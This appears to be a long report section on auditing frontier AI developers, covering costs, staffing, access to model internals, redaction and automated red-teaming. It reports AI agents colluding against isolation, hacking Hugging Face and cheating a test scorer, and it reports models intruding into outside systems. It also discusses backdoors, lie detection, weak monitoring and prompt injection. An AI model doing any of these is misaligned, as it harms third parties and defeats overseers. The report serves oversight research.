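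The estimates seem to be the right order of magnitude, but are more likely too low than too high. Computing costs seem most likely to exceed the estimate, so a developer budgeting for an audit should ask for a separate figure for them.

### Why depth costs more

A deeper audit covers more systems. If an AAL-1 audit of one system costs $300,000, auditing five would cost $1.5 million, unless the auditor could reuse some of the work. Examining how the company makes decisions would cost extra. Deeper audits also need more kinds of specialist, since someone who can judge a biological-weapons test is unlikely to know how to inspect a data centre.

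Confidential material has to stay secure while auditors use it. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the developer's premises, and closed test environments in which the developer can't see the auditor's tests. Some of this technology is immature. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Auditors also have to protect themselves. Ottenheimer reports that somebody stole one of METR's API keys and spent about $600,000 in credits over three weeks before anyone noticed.

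Test materials can be costly too. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says a client wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such vulnerabilities for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Ten would cost $500,000 to $1 million, as much as a whole audit at one of the lower levels. An auditor could spread that cost over several clients, but only until the software's makers fixed the vulnerabilities.

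Investigating what caused a model's behaviour takes more resources than testing the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants anyone thoroughly investigating an incident like the one at Hugging Face to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar events. METR thinks it would be even better to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. That requires retraining at least part of the model, which costs far more than sending it questions.

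Spending more does not always make an audit deeper. Some testers told Axios that they used to get weeks with a new model before its release and now get days. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, which a bigger team would only reach sooner. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable infrastructure to lower costs over time, but they add that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the stakes rise.

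### The shortage of auditors

Even a developer willing to pay for a deep audit may struggle to find a team. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but that a lack of talent held it back. METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to the interview, which 金融界 summarised in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Putting a team of six at each company, like the one at Anthropic, would take 30 of METR's 35 employees and leave only five for its research, its management and any other developer.

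New laws could increase demand quickly. A bill in Massachusetts would require annual compliance audits and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk roughly every four months, according to Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical questions and the related questions about how companies govern themselves. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but did not think the challenge insurmountable. A newspaper column about the audit law that Illinois passed in July was blunter. The law relies on "a profession that does not exist", in the words of Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

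The staffing needs of the Massachusetts plan look manageable. If each risk evaluation took 150 to 300 auditor days, as the AAL-1 estimate implies, three a year would occupy two to four full-time people per developer, or 10 to 20 people for five developers. The mix of skills may matter more than the number of people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody can audit a particular job if no one on the audit team has done it. A shallow audit of one system could probably do without meeting this demanding standard, but applying it to an audit of a whole frontier developer would rule out most small organisations working alone.

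Many people with the skills to audit AI systems have worked for the companies that need auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. They would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading the audit, but would let people with such stakes do narrow technical work if they disclose their holdings. They also suggest that large professional firms team up with specialist AI evaluators, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

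Most of this evidence is testimony from people who want the field to grow, and none of it compares the number of qualified auditors with the amount of work available. METR's salaries support the testimony, since a nonprofit would be unlikely to offer half a million dollars for skills that were easy to find. The shortage seems to be worst among people who can assess frontier models and the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues see a better-established supply of penetration testers and other assessors for conventional information security. A firm with a product like the refund agent can use those assessors for much of its audit, but it will still need someone who knows how to attack a language model.

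## How much of the system must the auditor see?

An auditor needs to see whatever could prove the developer's claim false, which depends on the claim. An auditor checking that the refund agent never pays out on old orders needs its code, permissions and payment records, but not the weights of the rented model. Checking that nobody can steal a frontier developer's weights requires staff permissions and network logs, and may not require querying the model at all. The hardest disputes are over claims about the model itself, such as that it has no backdoor or does not deceive its users. Auditors want to look inside the model to test these claims, and developers are reluctant to let them.

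### The case against black-box audits

Stephen Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of the auditors' side in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, summarises the argument. Black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their choices reflect their own ideas about what might go wrong. Testers who don't know how the developer designed the model can also mistake the cause of what they observe.

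An auditor who can only query a model may be unable to afford an exhaustive search for a backdoor. Suppose the model misbehaves only when it reads three particular words in a row, drawn from 10,000 common ones. There are a trillion such phrases, and trying them all at five cents each would cost $50 billion. An auditor with the training data could instead search it for the planted examples, and one with the weights could look for unusual activity inside the model. Both methods are affordable, though neither is sure to work.

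A more common problem is that testers who can't see the code mistake the reason for a system's behavior. If a chatbot refuses every request for another customer's address, a tester may conclude that the model has learned to protect addresses. But a filter may just be blocking the word "address", and then a request for "where she lives" will get through. Anyone who could read the code would see the filter in minutes.

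*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, by Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho, cites some direct evidence that access helps. In an "auditing game", teams looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, and a team that could only query the model did not. The game involved few teams, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights did. The paper also cites a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that read its text.

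### Why developers refuse

Developers worry first about their trade secrets. Hurel and colleagues use the term "capability reconstruction" for the risk that somebody learns enough about a company's training methods and data to build a similar model without copying any files. An evaluator who works with several rivals could unintentionally carry this knowledge between them. Privacy is another concern, because training data and usage logs can contain personal information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it.

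The most serious worry is that someone will steal the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where nobody could recall them. Hurel and colleagues also list stolen login credentials and contractors who left files open to the public, though most of their examples did not involve evaluators. The theft of METR's API key is a closer match, since it shows that an evaluator's security can fail.

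Some risk remains even if a developer refuses deeper access. Researchers have used ordinary queries to extract training data from language models and to steal part of a commercial model. Hurel and colleagues rate seven kinds of access against these and other threats, and conclude that every kind carries some risk. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, because an intruder could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safety training. They rate the risk of theft and accidental exposure as "high" for permission to read the internals, and consider queries and evaluation results among the least dangerous kinds of access.

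These ratings are expert judgements, drawn from three workshops, published research and consultations with 39 experts, some of whom work for frontier developers. Google supported the project. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and nobody seems to have measured how often an evaluator's access has led to a theft. The danger is real, but its size is unknown, so a developer can cite it to justify almost any refusal. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving evaluators "sufficient access" but does not define the term.

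### Can more queries replace deeper access?

Goyal and colleagues compared access to the system with two other resources that most arguments about access leave out: the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing capacity of the auditor's tools. If one resource can replace another, a developer that won't give an auditor more access to its model could offer more queries instead.

In the experiments, a small neural network acts as the auditor, learning one audit task from examples with known answers. The researchers call this network a probe, but this report calls it a detector because security testers use "probe" to mean a single test input. The researchers varied how much of the target model the detector could see, how many queries it got, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.

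A neural network works in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. At the lowest level of access, the detector received only the target's final answer. The next level added the raw score or the word probabilities behind that answer. Further levels added the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

The first task was to measure unfairness, meaning how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers, on artificial data. The detector received 4 to 100 answers from a classifier and estimated the gap between the groups. A gap of 1 would mean that everyone in one group got a yes and everyone in the other got a no.

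More queries and a bigger detector reduced error the most. Enlarging the detector reduced its average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and extra queries reduced the error of detectors that were already fairly large by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small effect makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the auditor can estimate it from the answers.

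In the second task, the auditor must catch a dishonest developer who secretly answers a query with the model's response to a different one. A bank, for instance, could be asked for its model's decision on one loan applicant and report the decision on a similar applicant who got the opposite result. The researchers trained another 1,500 small classifiers for this task and chose each substitute query so that the false response would look plausible.

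The detector's performance is measured by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

When the detector saw only the yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, seeing the raw score behind each answer raised the detector's score by 0.08, and seeing the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, plausibly because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of which query the model actually processed. When the detector saw more than the answers, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

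The third task was to detect lies told by four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each transcript, a model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The detector was given the question and the reply but not the instructions.

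| What the detector could see | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---:|---:|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A detector given one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one given 30 times as many transcripts and no hidden layers. Almost all the benefit came from that one layer, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the average score. Scores varied widely between models. From the reply text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model might not suit another.

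The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something dangerous. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind of lie, the scores for two of the models were close to 0.5. Extra transcripts often made the results on new lies slightly worse, and extra access did the same for some kinds of lies. This is probably because the detectors had partly learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie, which are absent from other lies.

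### What this means for a security audit

None of these tasks involves breaking into anything. The classifiers in the first two each took five numbers as input, whereas a frontier model takes in whole documents and may act through dozens of tools. The experiments gave access to the hidden layers at most, so they cannot show what an auditor gains from source code, logs, training data or the weights. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their curves do not represent all audit tasks.

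The score of 0.50 for catching a dishonest developer almost follows from how the task works, because a single yes or no contains hardly any information about the query that produced it. A paragraph of text contains far more, so an auditor can use statistical signatures to check whether two services run the same model. The result still shows that a developer can fake a bare verdict without effort, and that faking several layers of internal activity to match is harder.

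A lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 is less useful to auditors when lies are rare. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, the detector could catch about 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If 10 replies in 10,000 were lies, it would catch nine of them and raise about 500 false alarms. A detector with an AUROC of 0.67 and the same false alarm rate would catch only one or two.

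An auditor looking for deception in a new model doesn't know what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.98. Each result is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with those resources, so the detectors' failures don't show that access to internals is useless. A better method might get more out of the same hidden layer, and a skilled person could form a suspicion, change the question and look again, which these detectors could not do.

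Auditors should negotiate over all the terms of access together. A developer that refuses to share weights might still agree to run the auditor's code on one hidden layer, or to provide thousands of transcripts. Either would be more useful to an auditor looking for lies than a few extra weeks with a chat window. For an auditor of the refund agent, records of tool calls would be more useful than both.

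### The Hugging Face investigation

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the outside investigators got plenty of data but could not use the main model. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had set up a shared message board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym and were looking for ways to cheat its automated scorer.

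OpenAI and the three investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any attempts at concealment, and how the agents worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited the analysis to 7–13 July. The investigators report that the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

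The agreement left out some of the questions that matter most for safety, so the investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could hardly have answered the last question anyway, because they could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Investigators with only transcripts cannot change one detail of the situation and see whether the agent still attacks, as they could with a working model.

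Within those limits, more data changed the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators kept seeing the word "PHASEONE" in them and thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, and they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

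The investigators also needed computing capacity. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. By the third visit, OpenAI had raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the misconduct, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

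OpenAI could redact anything not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The private version of the report had more than a hundred, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

### What withheld material changed at Anthropic

Anthropic writes private and public versions of its risk reports, and outsiders who read both can tell whether the differences matter. METR (2026) made that judgment in March for a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, after receiving a version with five passages that the public one left out.

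The clearest example is from October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing the wrong goals was low. The three METR researchers agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

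The withheld examples therefore left the verdict the same but weakened one of the reasons for it. The reasons matter because the risk may stay low as models improve if good monitoring is what keeps it low, but each new model needs a fresh assessment if the risk is low because of the models' limited ability. A reader of the public report alone could not have judged which was the case.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither.

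A much deeper assessment followed in November. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, who held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. That is roughly 140 working days, near the lower end of what an AAL-1 budget would buy, but METR had far more access than AAL-1 provides.

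According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

The private material again changed how an outsider would read the public claim. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was accurate, but saying "about two" would have told readers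 more.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

In its June progress report, METR also says that access to four companies' internal information let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. But the Anthropic assessments suggest that a reviewer who sees more secret information can publish less of its work, and may have to ask readers to take its word for the most important parts.

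Gathering material for an auditor can reveal problems before the auditor reads any of it. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents in which its models had got into outside companies' systems, but the scan missed some relevant transcripts. The company found those in August while gathering material to share with METR, and they revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

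### Ways to share secrets safely

An auditor can examine secret material without taking it away. The simplest way is to work on the developer's premises, as the investigators did at OpenAI. They could ask staff what a dataset contained and request another if it was inadequate. But the developer controls the visits. The first visit to OpenAI was supposed to be the only one, and the report would have been much weaker if OpenAI had not invited the team back twice.

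A clean room is a closed workspace, physical or virtual, where auditors can open files and run analyses but cannot copy anything out. Hurel and colleagues recommend these "no-export environments" to protect the model from theft. Clean rooms suit documents, training records and code. But someone has to approve the notes that auditors take out, and a developer who does this can block embarrassing findings.

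A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware that keeps its contents hidden even from the people who run the machine. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and only the results they have agreed to release come out. The hardware can also sign a record of which software it ran, so neither side can secretly swap the model or the tests. An auditor would still have to confirm that customers get the same model. The technology is promising but unproven on large models, since OpenMined's trial used only small ones.

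Most of the other controls that Hurel and colleagues list are ordinary good practice: hardware keys for logging in, credentials that expire automatically, background checks on evaluators, and contracts that require them to destroy data afterwards. Their recommendation to log and review evaluators' sessions needs care. It would help catch a thief, but it would also show the developer which tests the auditor runs, and the developer could then train its next model to pass them. Storing the logs with a third party, and opening them only if someone suspects a breach, would reduce that risk.

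These arrangements protect model weights better than they protect trade secrets such as training methods. An enclave can stop an auditor from copying the weights, but an auditor who has seen a training method will remember it. To protect the method, developers have to rely on contracts and on the evaluator's reputation, or show it to very few people.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside each company, check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed. By October, six METR employees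 had desks at Anthropic.

The main objection is capture, in which overseers gradually come to serve the firm they oversee. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

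Such ties don't prove that METR's conclusions are biased, and its autumn reviews criticised Anthropic on several points. The objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could end the arrangement. A bank cannot remove supervisors whose findings it dislikes, because the law requires their presence.

This kind of pressure can affect people who are trying to be fair. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. An evaluator that has worked at one company for years, and needs its goodwill to stay, would presumably feel the pressure more.

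The other main objection is to redaction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science is not yet advanced enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. Developers seldom make claims about these risks that are precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't challenge the evaluator's judgement or develop better standards. Cotra was one of the Hugging Face investigators and has seen such evidence first-hand, but the essay gives her personal views.

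METR deals with redactions by disclosing them. Its agreement with Anthropic for the November assessment let it reveal whether the company had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. This prevents a developer from quietly turning a critical report into a favourable one, though readers still can't check the findings for themselves. Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous, but the redactions also protect its commercial lead.

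Embedded evaluators also have to be compared with the alternatives. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded teams with deep access to many outside auditors who are more independent but see less. Outsiders with only a chat window could not have discovered that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. But an embedded team may stop noticing things that an outsider would question.

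Developers could use both embedded evaluators and outside testers. Embedded evaluators would read the private evidence and publish specific predictions, for example that a safeguard blocks nearly all attempts to get help with a cyberattack. Outside testers could then attack the released product to check whether the predictions hold. They could not do this for models that only the company's own staff use, so someone other than the developer and its chosen evaluator, such as a regulator or a second audit team, would have to read the unredacted report.

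## Which parts of an audit can software do, and how much does that save?

Software can do much of the repetitive work in an audit. It can collect evidence that controls are switched on, scan code for known flaws, send thousands of probes to a model and, increasingly, carry out a whole attack by itself. The savings come from using fewer auditor days, since computing was already a tiny part of the price of a product audit. Some of those savings then go to paying people to check what the software reports.

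### Collecting evidence of controls

An auditor who wants to know whether every engineer logs in with a hardware key can ask for screenshots or connect a program to the login system. The program uses read-only permission to fetch the current settings, compares each one with a written rule, and saves the result with the date and time. For the refund agent, a similar program could confirm every night that the refund limit is still $200, that the code still checks an order's age, and that only the payments team can change the limit or the age check.

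Software can check a rule only if it can read the relevant settings and the rule is precise enough that a system could fail it. "Appropriate staff have access" is too vague, but a program can check "Only these four accounts can change the refund limit." Somebody still has to decide whether they are the right four accounts.

A program can also check every record instead of a sample. *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026) compares software that reads all of about 100,000 statements with three senior auditors who read 500 each quarter. If one statement in a thousand has an error, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of missing every error. The paper puts the manual work at $127,500 a year and the saving at more than $350,000 over three years. But both figures are based on all three auditors reading every sampled statement. If they split the sample,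 the manual work would cost $42,500 a year and the three-year saving would be closer to $100,000.

AI agents can also work on documents that need some interpretation. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested them on workpapers, in which financial auditors record their checks. The agents' median times ranged from 7 to 12 minutes, against an estimated 2 to 12 hours for an auditor, not counting senior review and corrections, which could be lengthy. In a separate test, ten models tried to correct 45 completed workpapers. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, raised the number that fully passed from 13 to 28, so a human reviewer would still have had to find the 17 that failed.

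### The US government's trial

The US government has tried automated evidence on real products through FedRAMP, its programme for vetting cloud services before federal agencies use them. Providers used to describe their controls in long written narratives, and FedRAMP (2025) admits that final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Under 20x, a new process announced in March 2025, providers show that they meet Key Security Indicators, largely through automated checks on the running service. Telos, a security vendor, says in its blog post *FedRAMP 20X* (2026) that the goal is to automate at least 80% of the requirements.

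In the first pilot, providers had to try to automate the checks for every indicator and have an independent assessor examine their approach (FedRAMP, 2025). Twenty-six submitted complete packages. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes that the checks could show a service's security almost in real time. But people still had to judge the automated evidence, and FedRAMP's staff finished reviewing only 13 of the packages before the pilot ended, which FedRAMP attributes to unexpected demand. FedRAMP also found that providers would have to commit a lot of their engineers' time.

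A second pilot, at a higher security level, drew 14 submissions and ended in March 2026. FedRAMP found that reviews went much faster when providers used a consistent machine-readable format, stated exactly what would make each check fail, and had the assessor review the code behind the checks. Assessors were still unsure how deeply to test.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the full 20x rules in June. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn the most common class of certificate under those rules. By then, seven products had a new entry-level certificate, and nearly 100 had started the process. The first entry-level certificate came more than 17 months after FedRAMP announced 20x.

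It is hard to say how much time the automation saved, because a simple before-and-after comparison would include savings that came from management changes. In 2025 FedRAMP also cut final reviews on its traditional route to under 30 days, mainly by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog and requiring less of each review. Reviewers now had to make sure that agencies knew the risks, instead of trying to eliminate every risk. The traditional route produced 131 authorisations that financial year, against a planned 50, while the automated pilot produced 13.

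Automation can also lead an overseer to ask for more checks. FedRAMP doesn't require a separate assessment plan or report for its new certificates, which saves paperwork, but assessors now have hundreds of additional rules to check. They still have to interview engineers and test what the engineers tell them.

### Scanning code, dependencies and settings

Scanners mostly look for flaws that somebody has already described. A code scanner reads source code without running it and looks for risky patterns, such as passing a user's text straight into a database command. A dependency scanner lists the outside packages in a product and checks their versions against public databases of known vulnerabilities. Configuration scanners compare cloud settings with recommended ones, and network scanners contact each machine to find out what software it runs. Depending on its type, a scanner needs the source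 code, a read-only account or a network connection, and it produces a list of possible flaws.

Language models can also search for flaws that match no stored pattern. SRLabs' *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) describes how a firm of code auditors used them. A model first summarised the code and traced how data moved through it. After the human auditors had finished, a model reviewed the code again. It found a handful of real flaws that they had missed, some of them serious. But about 80% of its reports were wrong, so auditors had to check about five reports for each real flaw.

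Confidential code adds another cost. SRLabs did not want to send clients' private code to an outside model provider, and estimated that it would need over $500,000 of hardware to run the most capable models itself. That would pay for more than 250 auditor days at $2,000 a day, so only a firm with many such clients could justify it. SRLabs chose smaller models instead.

These figures date from June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Chaliasos (2026), in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, places the turning point near the end of 2025. Chaliasos works for ZK Security, which sells an AI auditor, and reports that the firm's AI-assisted search has found real vulnerabilities in a Cloudflare cryptographic library and several other products. Because flaws are now so cheap to find, Chaliasos expects confirming and handling them to become the bottleneck.

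### The probe loop

Automated testing of a model or agent runs in a four-stage loop. Promptfoo, the open-source tool that Netguru used on its sales agent, covers the first three stages.

1. **Generator.** The auditor chooses types of failure to look for, such as revealing another customer's data. Promptfoo calls these plugins. A language model writes test cases for each plugin, and other routines, called strategies, turn each test case into many differently worded probes.
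2. **Tested system.** A short program called an adapter passes each probe to the system and records the response. An agent may respond by calling tools, so the auditor connects it to dummy services first.
3. **Judge model.** Another language model reads the response, compares it with a description of what counts as failure, and marks it as a pass or a fail.
4. **Triage.** A person reads the failures, throws out false alarms, groups duplicates, and repeats the rest to see how often they occur.

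The number of probes can make a test look broader than it is. Netguru's cut-down test used 19 plugins with five test cases each, so its 1,615 probes were 17 variations on each of 95 test cases. Netguru also warns that the tool's recommended settings are not an independent benchmark of thoroughness. A buyer should ask how many distinct test cases a vendor ran as well as how many probes it sent.

Netguru suggests saving money by testing every category lightly and then concentrating on those where the agent does badly. This reduces the number of probes, but the agent might pass a category by luck if it faces only a few tests. Netguru also found that smaller runs needed more manual review.

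Once an expert has found a flaw, the loop can keep testing for it. Chaliasos recommends that developers add each new type of bug to their automated tests, so that later versions of the product are tested against the same attack. For example, the hostile article that made the refund agent pay out money could be added to these tests permanently, along with dozens of rewordings.

### What false alarms cost

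Automated testing becomes expensive at triage, when an auditor has to check the flagged responses. If all 7,980 responses in Netguru's larger test were harmless and the judge model wrongly flagged 2% of them, an auditor would need a full working week to review the 160 or so false alarms.

If 20 of the responses were real failures and the judge flagged 18 of them, the auditor would have about 177 cases to read, of which one in ten would be a real failure. Reducing the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.5% would remove about 120 cases and save roughly $7,500 of the auditor's time, while making all the probes free would save $400.

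A second judge model could recheck whatever the first one flags. If it dismissed nine in ten of the false alarms and one in ten of the real failures, the auditor could read the remaining 32 cases in a day. But the second judge would miss two real failures, in addition to the two that the first judge missed. Two similar models may also misjudge the same responses, in which case the second would correct fewer of the first one's errors.

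A program can detect some failures without a human or model judging the response. It can check whether money moved in the refund agent's dummy account, and compare any customer record the agent reveals with the identity of the person who asked. These checks are cheaper and more reliable than asking a model whether a response seems unsafe. They require access to logs and accounts, so triage costs more if the developer gives the auditor only a chat window.

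At a frontier developer, software has to do most of the triage because there is too much for people to read. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan looked for things like public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At 15 minutes per transcript, that review would have taken more than 1,100 people a full year. The company's earlier search missed some transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to find them, so auditors who depend on such a search should first test it on known cases.

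### Agents that investigate a model

An AI agent can decide what to try next instead of working through a list as a probe library does. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes one such system, Petri, in which a researcher supplies a hypothesis, for example that a model will deceive its user under pressure. An auditor model then invents a scenario, simulates the tools that the tested model calls, and continues the conversation over many turns. Another tool, Bloom, examines particular kinds of misbehaviour in more depth. Researchers also used auditing agents to look for deception and hidden goals in Claude Opus 4 before its release.

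Such an agent needs a clear hypothesis, access to the tested model, and an auditor model that will play the role it is assigned. The auditor model may refuse, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditor models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested model look safer than it is. A report with no findings should therefore state how often the auditor model refused.

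Agents can also check an auditor's test materials. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an agent to examine the tasks in six published benchmarks, at an average cost of about 60 cents per task. Checking a 500-task benchmark this way costs $200 to $400, which is less than two hours of an auditor's time at $2,000 a day.

### Agents that attack a network

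*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of AI agents with professional testers. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to spend about ten hours looking for vulnerabilities in a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They ran several AI agents on the same network, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, one model supervises other models and assigns them tasks, and a separate module checks their findings before submitting them.

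Two versions of ARTEMIS were compared with ten professionals, using a scoring system that rewarded difficult and serious findings. One version came second overall, ahead of nine of the professionals, and cost $59 an hour, against $60 for a professional. The other beat five professionals and cost $18 an hour. Lin and colleagues highlight the $18 figure, which is for the weaker version.

The $60 is also an average salary, and clients pay more than that for a tester's time. The table below gives the cost per valid finding over ten hours, first at the salary rate and then at the fee the professionals received.

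| Tester | Cost for ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARTEMIS, cheaper version | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, stronger version | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Ten professionals, at $60 an hour | $6,000 | 69 | $87 |
| Ten professionals, at the fee paid | $20,000 | 69 | $290 |

The 69 findings include duplicates, since several people found the same flaws, and the table doesn't show how serious each finding was or the work of rejecting wrong reports. Five of the cheaper version's 11 submissions were invalid, as were two of the stronger version's 11, while eight of the ten professionals submitted nothing invalid. ARTEMIS once reported that a default password had worked when the website had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

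The trial was shorter than a normal penetration test, which usually takes one or two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about it and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions about small differences. The agents also ran on models from 2025, so their performance is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026.

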